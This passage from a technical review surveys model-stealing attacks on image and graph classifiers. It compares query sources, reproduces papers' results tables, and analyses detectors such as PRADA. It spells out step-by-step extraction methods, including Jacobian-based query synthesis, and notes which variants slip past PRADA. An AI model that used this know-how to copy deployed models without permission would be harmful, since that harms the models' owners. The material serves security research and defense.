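Results from small datasets also count against the strict version of the claim. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) compares students trained on the answers of a teacher with the same architecture to students trained on true labels. The accuracy gained from the teacher correlated strongly with how much closer the student's predictions came to the teacher's, though agreement never reached 100%. The correlation does not prove that imitation caused the gain, but it suggests that a teacher's answers carry something beyond the label when data are scarce. This is in line with the small advantage that Shafran and colleagues saw at 5%.

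### Training samples and fresh samples

Shafran and colleagues expected that fresh data from the same distribution might serve the attacker as well as the training set, but they did not test this. Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) compared the two on CIFAR-100 in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?* They split the training images at random into two equal halves and trained the teacher on one. They then trained students on the teacher's answers, without true labels, using the same half, the unused half, or both.

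The student trained on the teacher's own training images had higher test accuracy than the student trained on fresh images, but it agreed less with the teacher. A student trained on both sets of images had both advantages, though it also had twice as many images. The highest agreement was only around 85%.

A likely reason is that the teacher's answers on images it has memorized are close to the true labels, even for hard images it would have misclassified had they been new. A student trained on these answers learns the task well but gets few examples of the teacher's mistakes. Fresh images produce more of those mistakes, so a student trained on them copies the teacher more closely, including some of its errors. If so, training samples would suit an attacker who wants an accurate model, while fresh samples would suit one who needs a model that agrees with the teacher.

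In their extraction experiments, Liu and colleagues also found that surrogates generally agreed with the victim less when they were trained on its own training images. They divided each dataset into four equal parts and trained the victim on one. One attacker queried with images from that part and another with a part the victim had never seen. Liu and colleagues suggest that the victim's answers to images it was trained on are too confident to contain much information. But they gave the first attacker only 70% of the victim's part and the second attacker a whole part. For Fashion-MNIST, that was 12,250 images against 17,500, and the difference in size could account for some or all of the result. The experiment by Stanton and colleagues is better evidence because it used equal halves.

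New data similar to the victim's training data did not guarantee a close copy either. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a surrogate agreed with its victim on 92.7% of test images for Fashion-MNIST but only 52.4% for STL10, which has photographs of ten kinds of animal and vehicle. The STL10 victims were the most overfitted, meaning that they did far better on their training images than on new ones. Across all the victims, those that leaked more about which images they had trained on tended to be harder to copy, with a correlation of −0.82. With only four datasets, the effect of overfitting is hard to separate from the effects of task difficulty and the number of images.

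Stanton and colleagues also ran a control that extraction studies usually omit. They trained students on the answers of an independent teacher and measured how well those students agreed with the original teacher. The agreement was often nearly as high as for students trained on the original teacher's answers. Much of the agreement therefore arises because both models are usually right. This supports Shafran and colleagues, since a surrogate could reach a fairly high agreement score without having learned anything specific to its victim.

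### What the labels are worth

If an attacker mainly buys labels from the victim, the attack has to compete with other ways of buying labels. Shafran and colleagues worked this out for CIFAR-10 at 2024 prices. They priced the labeling of all 60,000 images, including the test set, at $2,000 with Google's service and $2,400 with Amazon's, which charged four cents an image. They treated the images themselves as free, because anyone can collect such pictures from the internet. Their cost condition then reduces to

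$$p_a < \frac{n\,p}{n_a}$$

where *np* is the owner's labeling bill, *n_a* the number of queries and *p_a* the price of a query. An attack with 20 million generated queries breaks even at

$$\frac{\$2{,}400}{20{,}000{,}000} = \$0.00012$$

per query, so even a minimal charge makes it unprofitable. An attacker who sends only 3,000 in-distribution images breaks even at $2,400/3,000, or 80 cents per query. Shafran and colleagues name Google as the labeling provider in this calculation but use the Amazon total. With Google's $2,000 the limits would be $0.0001 and about 67 cents.

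The 80-cent limit is more than the attacker should be willing to pay per query, because it compares the cost of a surrogate trained on 3,000 answers with the cost of labels for a much better model. In the paper's experiments, even 5,000 answers gave only 79.21% accuracy. The surrogate with 92.09% accuracy takes 25,000 queries, and dividing the same labeling cost by that number gives a limit of 9.6 cents per query.

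An attacker who already holds the images can also pay annotators to label them. At four cents each, 3,000 labels cost $120. If the victim's answers are worth no more than true labels, querying makes sense only if each query costs less than four cents, regardless of how much the owner spent.

Querying a victim model is more worthwhile when labels are expensive. Shafran and colleagues make an exception for medical data, which cost more to collect and label. If a specialist charged $5 to read a scan, an attacker with 3,000 unlabeled scans could save up to $15,000 by querying a diagnostic model instead. The attacker would still have to obtain the scans, and high collection costs limit how many attackers can do so.

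Querying also helps the attacker when the victim's answers contain more information than the available labels. Jagielski and colleagues found this with a victim trained on Instagram photographs, whose answers were more useful than the public labels. Stanton and colleagues saw a milder form of this effect in distillation, when they added generated images to the CIFAR-100 training set to make students match the teacher more closely. When the teacher was a single network of the same type as the student, agreement rose but the student's accuracy fell. Both rose when the teacher combined three networks, which made it more accurate than the student could be by itself. The "labeling oracle" description thus fits a victim that is no better than a model the attacker could train from ordinary labels, which is the usual situation in experiments on public datasets.

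### Graphs

More recent studies extend these results to graph neural networks. These networks classify the nodes of a graph, such as scientific papers linked by citations, using the features of each node and its neighbors. In *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models*, Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker unlabeled nodes from the same dataset as the victim's and allowed it 100 queries. The victim returned only hard labels.

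They compared ordinary training on 100 randomly chosen nodes with their own method, which passes every node through an untrained network with random weights, sorts the outputs into 100 clusters and queries one node from each. The attacker then trains only a small classifier on top of that network. The table also includes an earlier attack that generates its queries, which they ran with the same small budget.

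| Graph | Victim accuracy | Accuracy, random nodes | Accuracy, selected nodes | Agreement, selected nodes | Accuracy, generated queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics (researchers) | 96.0% | 89.9% | 91.2% | 92.7% | 55.5% |
| Photo (products) | 93.0% | 81.2% | 86.8% | 89.8% | 24.9% |
| CS (researchers) | 93.9% | 73.6% | 78.4% | 79.2% | 24.8% |
| Reddit (posts) | 94.8% | 47.0% | 82.5% | 82.7% | 13.6% |
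| WikiCS (articles) | 72.5% | 61.6% | 65.5% | 73.6% | 38.6% |

A hundred real nodes were far more useful than a hundred generated ones, however the attacker trained. This is a harsh test of generated queries, because the earlier attack normally uses about 25,000 query nodes. The large improvement on Reddit comes mostly from training fewer parameters, since the untrained network reached 76.9% there even with randomly chosen nodes.

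With ten queries, the copies were much less accurate. Podhajski and colleagues tested this on citation graphs, where the attacker held the entire graph and also trained on the nodes it had not queried. On Cora, a graph of computer science papers in seven classes, the best surrogate of one architecture reached 57.7% accuracy, against the victim's 83.3%. On PubMed, which has three classes, the figures were 69.9% and 80.0%.

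These attackers hold the nodes together with their links. *Dagger* (Song, Jia and Palanisamy, 2026) demonstrates that an attacker who has obtained only some of the nodes is worse off. Its attacker holds 5% of the nodes in the victim's training graph and only the links among them. On Cora, where a node has 3.9 neighbors on average, a node in a random 5% sample keeps about 0.2 of them. The attacker therefore submits most of the 135 sampled nodes without any neighbors. The input as a whole is unlike the graph the victim learned from, even though every node in it is a training sample.

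Song and colleagues found that the victim's accuracy generally fell as they removed links, and that victims with different architectures gave different labels more often. On isolated nodes from a graph of computer products, the labels from two architectures matched as little as 51% of the time. The labels also became unbalanced. For one victim on Cora, the most frequent label occurred up to 45 times as often as the rarest, and another victim never predicted one of the seven classes.

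An attacker who trains on such answers in the usual way learns very little. Song and colleagues adapted an earlier attack to query with the 135 real nodes, and its surrogate reached 29.64% accuracy on Cora. With a synthetic graph of the same size, accuracy was 26.57%, the same as putting every paper in one class. Their own method raised accuracy to 71.83% and agreement to 73.68% with the same number of real nodes. It first classifies each node from its features, then spreads the results along any remaining links. It also blends nodes of different classes during training and gives rare classes more weight.

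Two ways of using the same amount of real data gave results 42 points apart, which qualifies Shafran and colleagues' conclusion that access to in-distribution data matters more than anything else about the attack. Their comparison covered only images and text, where each input is complete in itself. Graph data, even from the right source, may be too incomplete to be useful in ordinary training.

Song and colleagues also inspected the published code of earlier graph attacks. In most cases, the code passed the full graph to the victim and restricted only which answers the attacker saw. The victim could then use neighbors that the attacker was not supposed to have, which made its labels better and the reported attacks stronger than they would have been under the stated assumptions.

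### Tables, medical images and text

Baltz, Hara and Aïvodji (2026), in *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity*, tested attackers who had fresh in-distribution data, using several types of input. They trained each victim on 60% of a dataset, gave the attacker another 20% and kept the rest for testing. The surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. One attack was a version of Knockoff Nets that adapts its choice of queries, and the other was a simpler attack that trains the surrogate on the victim's answers to a fixed set of queries.

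Agreement between the surrogates and the victims was mostly high. With Knockoff Nets, it was more than 91% on each of three tasks using US Census data (predicting income, employment and whether someone has moved house). Both attacks reached about 96% on chest X-rays and between 92% and 95% on financial news sentences, but agreement was only about 81% on breast ultrasound images. An attacker with suitable unlabeled scans can therefore copy some medical classifiers closely, but not all.

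Baltz and colleagues then asked how much surrogates with similar agreement can differ from one another. They took each stolen model and made thousands of variants by randomly switching off between 1% and 10% of its units, a technique called dropout. For a set of variants *S* and the original surrogate *h*₀, they calculated two measures of disagreement over *n* test inputs:

$$\text{Discrepancy} = \max_{h\in S}\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

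$$\text{Ambiguity} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\max_{h\in S}\mathbf{1}[h(x_i)\neq h_0(x_i)]$$

Discrepancy is the largest share of inputs on which any single variant differs from the surrogate. Ambiguity is the share of inputs on which at least one variant differs from the surrogate. For the chest X-rays under Knockoff Nets, ambiguity rose from 30% at the lowest dropout rate to 72% at the highest, while agreement with the victim stayed near 96%.

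The ambiguity figures are less alarming than they sound, because ambiguity grows with the number of variants and can be as large as that number times the discrepancy. With 5,000 variants, each needs to differ on only 0.02% of inputs for ambiguity to reach 100%. This explains why ambiguity reached 100% at low dropout in the house-moving task although discrepancy stayed near zero. Discrepancy is more relevant to an attacker, who will use one copy. It stayed below 4.35% for the X-rays but was between 8% and 10% for the income task even at low dropout, so two copies that look equally good could give different answers for up to one person in ten.

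The variants also differed in how they treated racial groups. On the Census tasks, Baltz and colleagues compared predictions for white and Black people, such as the share of each group that received a positive prediction. The gaps between the groups varied noticeably among variants of the income and employment surrogates, but much less for the house-moving task. A copy can therefore match the victim on overall agreement and still distribute its errors differently.

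All the variants come from a single stolen model per attack and dataset. Baltz and colleagues did not train new surrogates on different query sets, so their results don't show whether more or better data would narrow the differences. They also did not make the same kind of variants from the victim, and those might vary just as much.

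## Expanding a small seed set with synthetic queries

An attacker with only ten natural images of each class quickly runs out of queries. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) proposed computing more queries from those images. Their method, Jacobian-based dataset augmentation, uses the surrogate to determine how to alter each image, then queries the victim for the altered image's label, which can be a hard label.

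### How the set grows

For a victim that classifies handwritten digits, the attack runs as follows:

1. The attacker collects a seed set, for instance ten images of each digit.
2. The attacker picks an architecture for the surrogate that suits the type of input, such as a convolutional network for images.
3. The attacker sends every image that has no label yet to the victim and records the answers.
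4. The attacker trains the surrogate on all the labeled images.
5. The attacker computes one new image from each image in the set, adds the new images and goes back to step 3.

Step 5 relies on the Jacobian, the table of derivatives showing how each class probability changes as each pixel changes. The attacker cannot compute the victim's Jacobian but can compute the surrogate's exactly. Let *S_r* be the set after *r* rounds, *c*(*x*) the class that the victim named for image *x*, and *s_c*(*x*) the surrogate's probability for class *c*. The next set is

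$$S_{r+1} = \{\,x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x s_{c(x)}(x)\big) : x \in S_r\,\} \cup S_r$$

The gradient ∇ₓ has one entry per pixel, and sgn keeps only the sign of each entry. With a step size λ of 0.1 and pixel values between 0 and 1, each pixel becomes lighter or darker by a tenth of the full range. Papernot and colleagues reasoned that the surrogate's output varies most in this direction, so the victim's labels for the modified images should help the surrogate approximate the victim's class boundaries. They had also tried querying with random noise, but the surrogates failed to learn from it.

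As written, the formula raises the surrogate's probability for the image's own class. Juuti, Szyller and colleagues (2018), in *PRADA*, describe the same method with the gradient of the training loss, −log *s_c*. This gradient has the opposite sign, so their version moves the image toward a border with another class.

Each round creates one new image from every image in the set and keeps the originals, so the set doubles. A seed set of *n* images grows to *n*·2^*r* after *r* rounds, so 100 seeds become 6,400 images after six rounds. The attacker sends each image once, so these 6,400 images require 6,400 queries, and only one in 64 uses a natural image.

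### The MNIST experiment

Papernot and colleagues uploaded the MNIST training images to MetaMind, an online service that trained models automatically and hid their design. The resulting victim model was 94.97% accurate. They attacked it once with 150 seeds from the MNIST test set and once with 100 digits they had drawn on a laptop trackpad. The query counts in the table follow from the doubling.

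| Rounds | Queries, MNIST seeds | Surrogate accuracy | Queries, drawn seeds | Surrogate accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 24.86% | 100 | 18.70% |
| 2 | 600 | 65.38% | 400 | 29.79% |
| 3 | 1,200 | 74.86% | 800 | 36.87% |
| 4 | 2,400 | 80.36% | 1,600 | 40.64% |
| 6 | 9,600 | 81.20% | 6,400 | 67.00% |

The larger number of queries from the MNIST seeds doesn't explain their advantage, because 1,200 queries synthesized from them gave a better surrogate than 6,400 synthesized from the drawn digits. The source of the seeds still matters after six rounds of synthesis. With the MNIST seeds, the last two rounds quadrupled the number of queries but improved the surrogate by less than a point.

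Both surrogates classify digits poorly, which would be a problem for an attacker who wants to replace the victim. Papernot and colleagues accepted the low accuracy because they wanted adversarial examples that would also fool the victim. They altered the MNIST test images to mislead each surrogate, changing pixels by up to 0.3 of their range. The victim misclassified 84.24% of the images made with the first surrogate and 78.72% of those made with the second, a much smaller gap than the 14 points between the surrogates' accuracies. On GTSRB, adversarial examples from a surrogate with 60.12% accuracy worked about as well as, or better than, those from two surrogates with 71.42% accuracy.

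### Limiting the number of queries

Because the set doubles, nine rounds turn 100 seeds into 51,200 queries. Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow (2016), in *Transferability in Machine Learning*, slowed this growth with reservoir sampling, a standard way to draw a fixed number of items at random from a list of any length. The first *s* rounds run normally. In every later round, the attacker draws *k* images from the current set and computes new images only from those. After *r* rounds, the number of queries is

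$$n\cdot 2^{s} + k\,(r-s)$$

With 100 seeds, *s* = 3, *k* = 400 and *r* = 9, the total is 800 + 2,400 = 3,200 queries instead of 51,200. With ten rounds, it is 3,600 instead of 102,400.

To draw the sample, the attacker goes through the set once and puts the first *k* images into *k* slots. Each later image, the *i*-th in the list, has probability *k*/*i* of replacing a randomly chosen image in the slots. At the end, every image is equally likely to be in the sample.

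Papernot and colleagues also reversed the sign of the step every three rounds. Repeated steps in one direction can push pixel values past black or white, and the attacker then has to clip them to the permitted range. Papernot and colleagues tested both changes on MNIST with 100 seeds and five types of victim. The table shows a neural network surrogate's agreement with the victim after nine rounds.

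| Victim | Original method | With reversing steps | With reversing steps and sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 78.01% | 89.28% | 82.90% |
| Logistic regression | 82.17% | 89.16% | 83.33% |
| Support vector machine | 79.68% | 83.79% | 77.22% |
| Decision tree | 62.75% | 61.10% | 48.62% |
| Nearest neighbors | 81.83% | 85.67% | 82.46% |
| *Queries* | *51,200* | *51,200* | *3,200* |

Papernot and colleagues write that the sampled version still beats the original, but this is true for only three of the five victims, not for the support vector machine or the decision tree. They didn't test sampling without the reversing steps, so the effect of sampling can be seen only by comparing the last two columns. For the neural network, using one sixteenth of the queries lowered agreement by 6.4 points, which suggests that most of the synthetic images had added little.

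### What synthetic queries add to natural ones

Juuti and colleagues repeated the attack on MNIST and GTSRB with ten seeds per class and far more queries, using 102,400 for MNIST and about 110,000 for GTSRB, which has 43 classes. They measured agreement with an F-score for each class, averaged over the classes. A class scores well only if the surrogate assigns it most of the images that the victim does and few others. Rare traffic signs therefore count as much as common ones, and the scores can differ from the percentage of matching labels.

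Juuti and colleagues changed how the attacker trains the surrogate as well as how it makes queries. The original method uses a fixed learning rate and ten passes through the data in each round. They instead chose the learning rate and number of passes by cross-validation, testing different values on held-out parts of the seed set.

For the queries, they picked a random class *t* other than the victim's answer and moved the image toward it:

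$$x' = x + \lambda\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x \log s_t(x)\big)$$

Their best version splits this step into several smaller ones and recomputes the gradient each time. They also tried a method that doesn't use the surrogate and instead raises or lowers each color channel by the same amount across the whole image. For the grayscale MNIST images, this changes only the brightness.

| Query set | Training | Agreement, MNIST | Agreement, GTSRB |
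|---|---|---|---|
| 10 natural images per class | original | 40.0% | 4.8% |
| 10 natural images per class | tuned | 82.9% | 32.0% |
| 50 natural images per class | tuned | 93% | 47% |
| 10 per class plus synthetic, original method | original | 95.1% | 16.9% |
| 10 per class plus synthetic, original method | tuned | 96.0% | 39.6% |
| 10 per class plus synthetic, random target classes | tuned | 97.9% | 47.6% |
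| 10 per class plus synthetic, random color changes | tuned | 88.9% | 62.5% |

Much of the improvement over the original method came from better training of the surrogate rather than from the queries. On GTSRB, the attack with random target classes scored 30.7 points higher than the original attack, and better training accounts for 22.7 of those points. Training also explains why the 2016 surrogates started so badly. With tuned settings, a surrogate trained on 100 natural digits reached 82.9% agreement before any synthetic queries.

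Natural images were far more efficient than synthetic queries. On GTSRB, going from 10 to 50 natural images per class took 1,720 more queries and raised agreement by about 15 points. It took almost 110,000 synthetic queries with random target classes to achieve the same gain. On MNIST, the synthetic queries produced a closer copy than 500 natural images did, but required about 200 times as many queries. With natural images, soft labels added at most 3 points of agreement.

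*Defending Against Machine Learning Model Stealing Attacks Using Deceptive Perturbations* (2018) also compared natural samples with Jacobian augmentation. The natural samples gave the most accurate surrogate when the attacker shifted and flipped them during training. Seeds are a small but essential part of the query set. Uniform random inputs left the surrogate at the level of guessing. Juuti and colleagues got the same result with an older attack that starts from random points and then queries near the surrogate's class borders. Agreement was 6.3% on MNIST after 102,400 queries and 0.2% on GTSRB after about 110,000.

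The original method's 16.9% on GTSRB is far below the 71.42% accuracy that Papernot and colleagues had reported. They had used 1,000 seeds, more than twice as many as Juuti and colleagues, and they measured plain accuracy. GTSRB also contains up to 30 photographs of the same physical sign. Juuti and colleagues made sure that no sign appeared in both the attacker's images and the test images. Papernot and colleagues hadn't done this, so their figure may be too high.

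Random color changes produced the best queries for copying the classifier, but those queries worked poorly for preparing an attack on it. On GTSRB, Juuti and colleagues made adversarial examples meant to push the victim toward a particular wrong class. Only 27.5% succeeded with the color-change queries, compared with 41.1% with the original method and 84.8% with queries generated using random target classes.

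### Why the new points overlap

The doubling rule may explain why so many queries can be redundant. After six rounds, each seed has 64 descendants, counting the seed itself. In each round, a descendant either took a step or stayed put, so the number that took exactly *j* steps is the binomial coefficient "6 choose *j*", which is 1, 6, 15, 20, 15, 6 and 1 for *j* from 0 to 6.

If the surrogate's gradient had the same signs in every round and everywhere near the seed, all descendants with the same number of steps would end up at the same point, regardless of which rounds they took them in. The 64 images would occupy only seven points, and after ten rounds 1,024 images would occupy only eleven. In practice, retraining the surrogate changes the gradient and separates some of the images that would otherwise coincide. The less the gradient changes, the more queries the attacker uses on images that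 the victim has, in effect, already labeled.

Juuti and colleagues illustrated the problem with a small network that sorts points in a plane into three classes. The original method always moves points toward the nearest other class, and it produced no new points after its first step. Varying the target class and taking smaller steps spread the points out. In their MNIST experiment, agreement on images of random noise stopped rising after the sixth round, or 6,400 queries, however they trained the surrogate, and they suspected the same cause.

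Even without any overlap, the queries would stay close to the seeds. Six steps of 0.1 can change a pixel by at most 0.6, and the average descendant is only three steps from its seed. Each descendant is therefore the seed image with a pattern laid over it. These steps are unlikely to produce the same digit in another person's handwriting, or a traffic sign photographed from the side. In the bound derived earlier, the query distribution *q* therefore covers small neighborhoods around the seeds and is zero on most of the task.

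This is less of a problem on MNIST because its digits are centered, equal in size and fairly similar to one another. Traffic signs vary much more in lighting and angle. Juuti and colleagues think that random color changes helped on GTSRB because its photographs differ greatly in contrast. If so, the method worked by imitating a difference between real photographs, without using the surrogate's gradient.

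The regular steps also make the queries recognizable, and Juuti and colleagues used this to build a detector called PRADA. For each query, it measures the distance to the nearest earlier query that the victim put in the same class, using a stored selection of past queries. In ordinary use, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. Synthetic images lie at similar distances from the images they came from, which produces spikes. PRADA applies the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks for a bell-shaped distribution, and raises an alarm when the test score falls below a threshold. It caught the original method after 120 queries on MNIST and 430 on GTSRB, soon after the synthetic queries began or just as they did, and raised no false alarms in simulated ordinary use. At the same GTSRB threshold, it missed the attack with random target classes. Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *D-ADD* that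 PRADA barely distinguishes an attacker who queries with natural images from an ordinary user, so it detects this way of making queries more than extraction in general.

### Harder datasets

The method also does poorly on GTSRB in other tests. *MAZE* (2020) reports that it works well on MNIST, but that its surrogates reach only 0.13 times the victim's accuracy on GTSRB and 0.18 times on SVHN. The SVHN surrogate is therefore at most 18% accurate at recognizing ten digits. SVHN victims are not especially hard to copy, since Truong and colleagues reached 84.1% on one using only random noise, though they had soft labels.

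The most recent results come from *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?* (Moshruba and Parsa, 2026), which compares spiking victims with ordinary convolutional networks. The units in a spiking network exchange brief pulses over a series of time steps. The attacker had ten seeds per class, hard labels and up to 102,400 queries. Agreement is again a plain share, not an F-score. The table covers the convolutional victims.

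| Source of synthetic queries | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original method | 96.1% | 77.5% | 24.4% |
| Several small steps toward the nearest border | 87.0% | 78.7% | 22.6% |
| Several small steps toward random classes | 98.4% | 80.7% | 24.9% |
| Random color or brightness changes | 83.4% | 72.8% | 30.7% |
| *Victim's own accuracy* | *98.49%* | *92.51%* | *80.21%* |

Every version failed on CIFAR-10, even though the seeds came from the dataset's training images and the surrogate had the same architecture as the victim. Shafran and colleagues' attacker reached 79.21% accuracy with 5,000 real training images. That attacker also received soft labels and faced a different victim, but the gap is far too large for those differences alone to explain. A hundred photographs of animals and vehicles contain too little of the variety in CIFAR-10, and small changes to their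 pixels don't add what is missing.

Moshruba and Parsa also measured agreement on images of random noise. The original method's CIFAR-10 surrogate matched the ordinary victim on 65.4% of noise images but only 24.4% of real test images. With color changes, the surrogate matched it on 14.6% of noise images and 30.7% of test images. The 65.4% may overstate how well the surrogate copied the victim, because a victim that assigns most noise to a few classes is easy to match on noise. Still, the results are consistent with the idea that gradient steps move the queries away from natural images while color changes keep them closer.

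Where the method works, most of the benefit comes from the early synthetic queries. In separate runs on MNIST, the surrogate agreed with the ordinary victim on about 72% of test images after training on the seeds alone. The first 700 synthetic queries raised agreement to about 90%, and the remaining 101,600 added 6.5 percentage points.

The spiking victims may give different labels for the same image because they turn each pixel into random pulses. A single answer matched the most common one 99.7% of the time on MNIST test images, but only 63.6% of the time on random noise. Synthetic queries that drift away from real digits are therefore likely to get less reliable labels. In the separate runs with the original method, agreement with the spiking MNIST victim peaked at 89.6% after 12,800 queries and then fell to 85.9%. Moshruba and Parsa suggest that unreliable labels had accumulated as the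 queries moved further from the data.

They then had the attacker send each image five times and keep the most frequent label, which limited it to 20,480 different images. Agreement on the MNIST test set was 90.2%, almost the same as the 90.3% in the main experiment, which used up to 102,400 different images. For this victim, more reliable labels made up for the loss of four fifths of the synthetic images. The share of the surrogate's adversarial examples that made the victim predict the intended class also rose, from 1.9% to 12.0%, about the same as for the ordinary victim. The gap in test agreement between the two kinds of victim remained, and Moshruba and Parsa could not explain it. On CIFAR-10, the spiking victim was somewhat easier to copy, with agreement between 27% and 38%, possibly because it was a weaker classifier with simpler class boundaries.

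Researchers still use the method to test defenses, usually in modified form. *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) includes both the original and the version with random target classes. *RADEP* (2025) tests the random-target version alongside CloudLeak, another attack that synthesizes queries. CloudLeak starts from a surrogate pre-trained on outside data, which makes up for some of what the seeds lack. *Neural Honeytrace* (2025) starts the random-target attack with 10,000 natural images to improve its performance and stops at 50,000 queries, so one query in five is natural, compared with about one in a thousand in Juuti and colleagues' MNIST experiments. An attacker with 10,000 suitable images could train a reasonable surrogate without synthesis, so success in such a test does not show that 100 seeds would be enough.

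## Querying with unrelated public images such as ImageNet

An attacker who lacks even a seed set can download a large public image collection, pick images at random and send them to the victim model, ignoring any labels that come with them. An ordinary classifier has no "none of these" class, so it assigns one of its own classes to every image. For example, a victim model that recognizes facial expressions might label a photograph of a teapot "surprise". The attacker trains the surrogate on these labels as if they were correct, and researchers then test it on real faces.

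### Millions of photographs with hard labels

*Copycat CNN* (Correia-Silva, Berriel and colleagues, 2018) queried three victims with 3,297,259 images from ImageNet collections and 123,403 from Microsoft COCO, another set of everyday photographs. One victim sorted faces into seven expressions, another sorted objects into nine of the ten CIFAR-10 classes, and the third sorted satellite images by whether they showed a crosswalk. Each returned only a hard label. All victims and surrogates used the VGG-16 architecture.

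For comparison, they also queried with a smaller set of task images from a different source than the victim's training data. For example, the victim for object classification was trained on CIFAR-10, and they queried it with images from STL-10. They then trained another model on the same task images with the true labels. The accuracies are averages over the classes.

| Training data | Expressions | Objects | Crosswalks |
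|---|---|---|---|
| Public images, victim's labels | 83.0% | 94.0% | 95.0% |
| Task images, victim's labels | 83.4% | 90.0% | 94.9% |
| Public images, then task images, victim's labels | 87.4% | 94.0% | 95.1% |
| Task images, true labels | 82.5% | 82.1% | 92.8% |
| *Victim's own accuracy* | *88.7%* | *95.3%* | *95.8%* |

Public images produced good copies of all three victim models but required many queries. For facial expressions, 3.4 million public images did slightly worse than 65,660 task images. Those task images apparently came from only 980 different photographs, because Correia-Silva and colleagues had made 66 altered copies of each one.

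With STL-10 images, the victim's labels also gave higher accuracy on the object task than the true labels did (90.0% compared with 82.1%). The two sets of labels differ only on images that the victim got wrong, so copying its mistakes seems to have helped. The "labeling oracle" description by Shafran and colleagues may therefore not hold for images from another source, since they compared labels only on the victim's own training images.

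Correia-Silva and colleagues discarded images until each class was as common as in the victim's training data. This removed more than 40% of the images and didn't improve the copies. Nayak and colleagues saw large gains from balancing sets of random noise, but with millions of natural images, most classes may already have enough examples.

A fourth test used Microsoft's Emotion API, a commercial service at the time. The 3.42 million queries took almost four days and cost $342. The surrogate reached 34.1% accuracy on the test faces, and the service reached 35.1%. These similar accuracies are weak evidence of copying, because Correia-Silva and colleagues did not measure how often the two models agreed, and models with these accuracies could agree on anywhere from 0% to 99% of the images.

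### Tens of thousands of photographs with soft labels

Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018), in *Knockoff Nets*, used far fewer queries but let the attacker see the probability of every class. Their victim models classified 256 kinds of everyday object (the Caltech256 dataset), 200 bird species, 67 kinds of indoor scene, and five stages of diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease that doctors diagnose from retinal scans. In the 2019 conference version, Orekondy and colleagues add that the approach of Tramèr and colleagues did no better than guessing when they tested it.

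The attacker drew 60,000 images at random from ImageNet or from OpenImages, a collection of photographs from the website Flickr. Orekondy and colleagues also trained a surrogate on the victim's answers to the images the victim was trained on, about 23,300 for objects, 6,000 for birds, 14,300 for scenes and 34,100 for retinas.

| Query set | Objects | Birds | Scenes | Retinas |
|---|---|---|---|---|
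| Victim's training images | 82.6% | 70.3% | 74.4% | 54.3% |
| ImageNet | 75.4% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 47.7% |
| OpenImages | 73.6% | 65.6% | 69.9% | 47.0% |
| *Victim's own accuracy* | *78.8%* | *76.5%* | *74.9%* | *58.1%* |
| *Victim's classes found in ImageNet* | *42%* | *1%* | *15%* | *0%* |
| *Victim's classes found in OpenImages* | *44%* | *0.5%* | *6%* | *0%* |

When the attacker queried with ImageNet images instead of the victim's training images, the extracted model was 2.3 to 7.9 points less accurate. The gap was smallest for birds, but there the attacker sent ten times as many public images as the victim had training images.

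The target model's answers to unrelated images often look absurd. Caltech256 has a class for Buddha statues, and ImageNet does not. For one ImageNet photograph, the target model returned probabilities of 0.49 for Buddha, 0.06 for cake and 0.05 for minotaur. After training on such answers, the surrogate assigned the Buddha class a probability of 0.68 for an actual Buddha image from the test set. The results for ImageNet and OpenImages never differed by more than 3.4 points, and Orekondy and colleagues conclude that any large, varied set of images will do. But both collections are mostly ordinary photographs, so the comparison covers only a narrow range of sources.

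Returning less detailed outputs had a limited effect on the accuracy of surrogates trained to copy the Caltech256 victim. The surrogates kept 99% of their accuracy when the probabilities were rounded to two decimals, and 91% when only the two highest probabilities were returned. With hard labels, they kept 76% to 84%, depending on the query budget.

*Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) contrasts Knockoff Nets, which uses thousands of queries, with attacks using generated images, which require millions. Copycat CNN also used millions of queries with natural images, so such images alone do not guarantee a small number of queries.

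### A replication with weaker copies

*Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (Atli, Szyller and colleagues, 2019) repeated the Knockoff Nets attack with 100 images from each of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, for a total of 100,000 queries. It kept three of the original tasks and added GTSRB and CIFAR-10. All five victim models were ResNet-34 networks pretrained on ImageNet.

| Victim's task | Classes | Victim accuracy | Surrogate, soft labels | Surrogate, hard labels |
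|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (Caltech256) | 256 | 74.6% | 68.5% | 41.9% |
| Birds | 200 | 77.2% | 54.8% | 18.0% |
| Retinas | 5 | 71.1% | 59.3% | 54.7% |
| Traffic signs (GTSRB) | 43 | 98.1% | 92.4% | 91.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 94.6% | 71.1% | 53.6% |

With soft labels, accuracy ranged from 54.8% to 92.4%. The bird surrogate was 13 points less accurate than the original one, despite using more queries. Atli and colleagues suspect this is because the two groups used different ImageNet images. But two large random samples from the same collection should be very similar, so some unreported difference in training seems at least as likely.

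Atli and colleagues reported different numbers in a revised version of their paper, where the soft-label surrogates reach 94.8% for traffic signs and 88.2% for CIFAR-10, with equally accurate victims. The comparison with hard labels still uses the older 71.1% for CIFAR-10. They also describe the loss from hard labels on that task as low or zero, although their table shows a loss of 17.5 points. The CIFAR-10 row is therefore the least reliable.

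Hard labels had a large and clear effect on the two tasks with 200 or more classes. The bird surrogate lost two thirds of its accuracy. With so many classes, a single label gives far less information than the full list of probabilities.

### What "unrelated" can hide

Public images could succeed as queries for three reasons that do not depend on unrelated data being useful. ImageNet may contain the victim's classes, its photographs may resemble the task's images in color and texture, and the surrogate may have been pretrained on ImageNet.

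Classes shared between the public images and the victim's task do not seem to explain most of the success. Orekondy and colleagues found that surrogates were more accurate on shared classes but still scored more than 70% on the others. OpenImages also produced a better copy of the victim model for scenes than ImageNet did, although it contains fewer of the scene classes.

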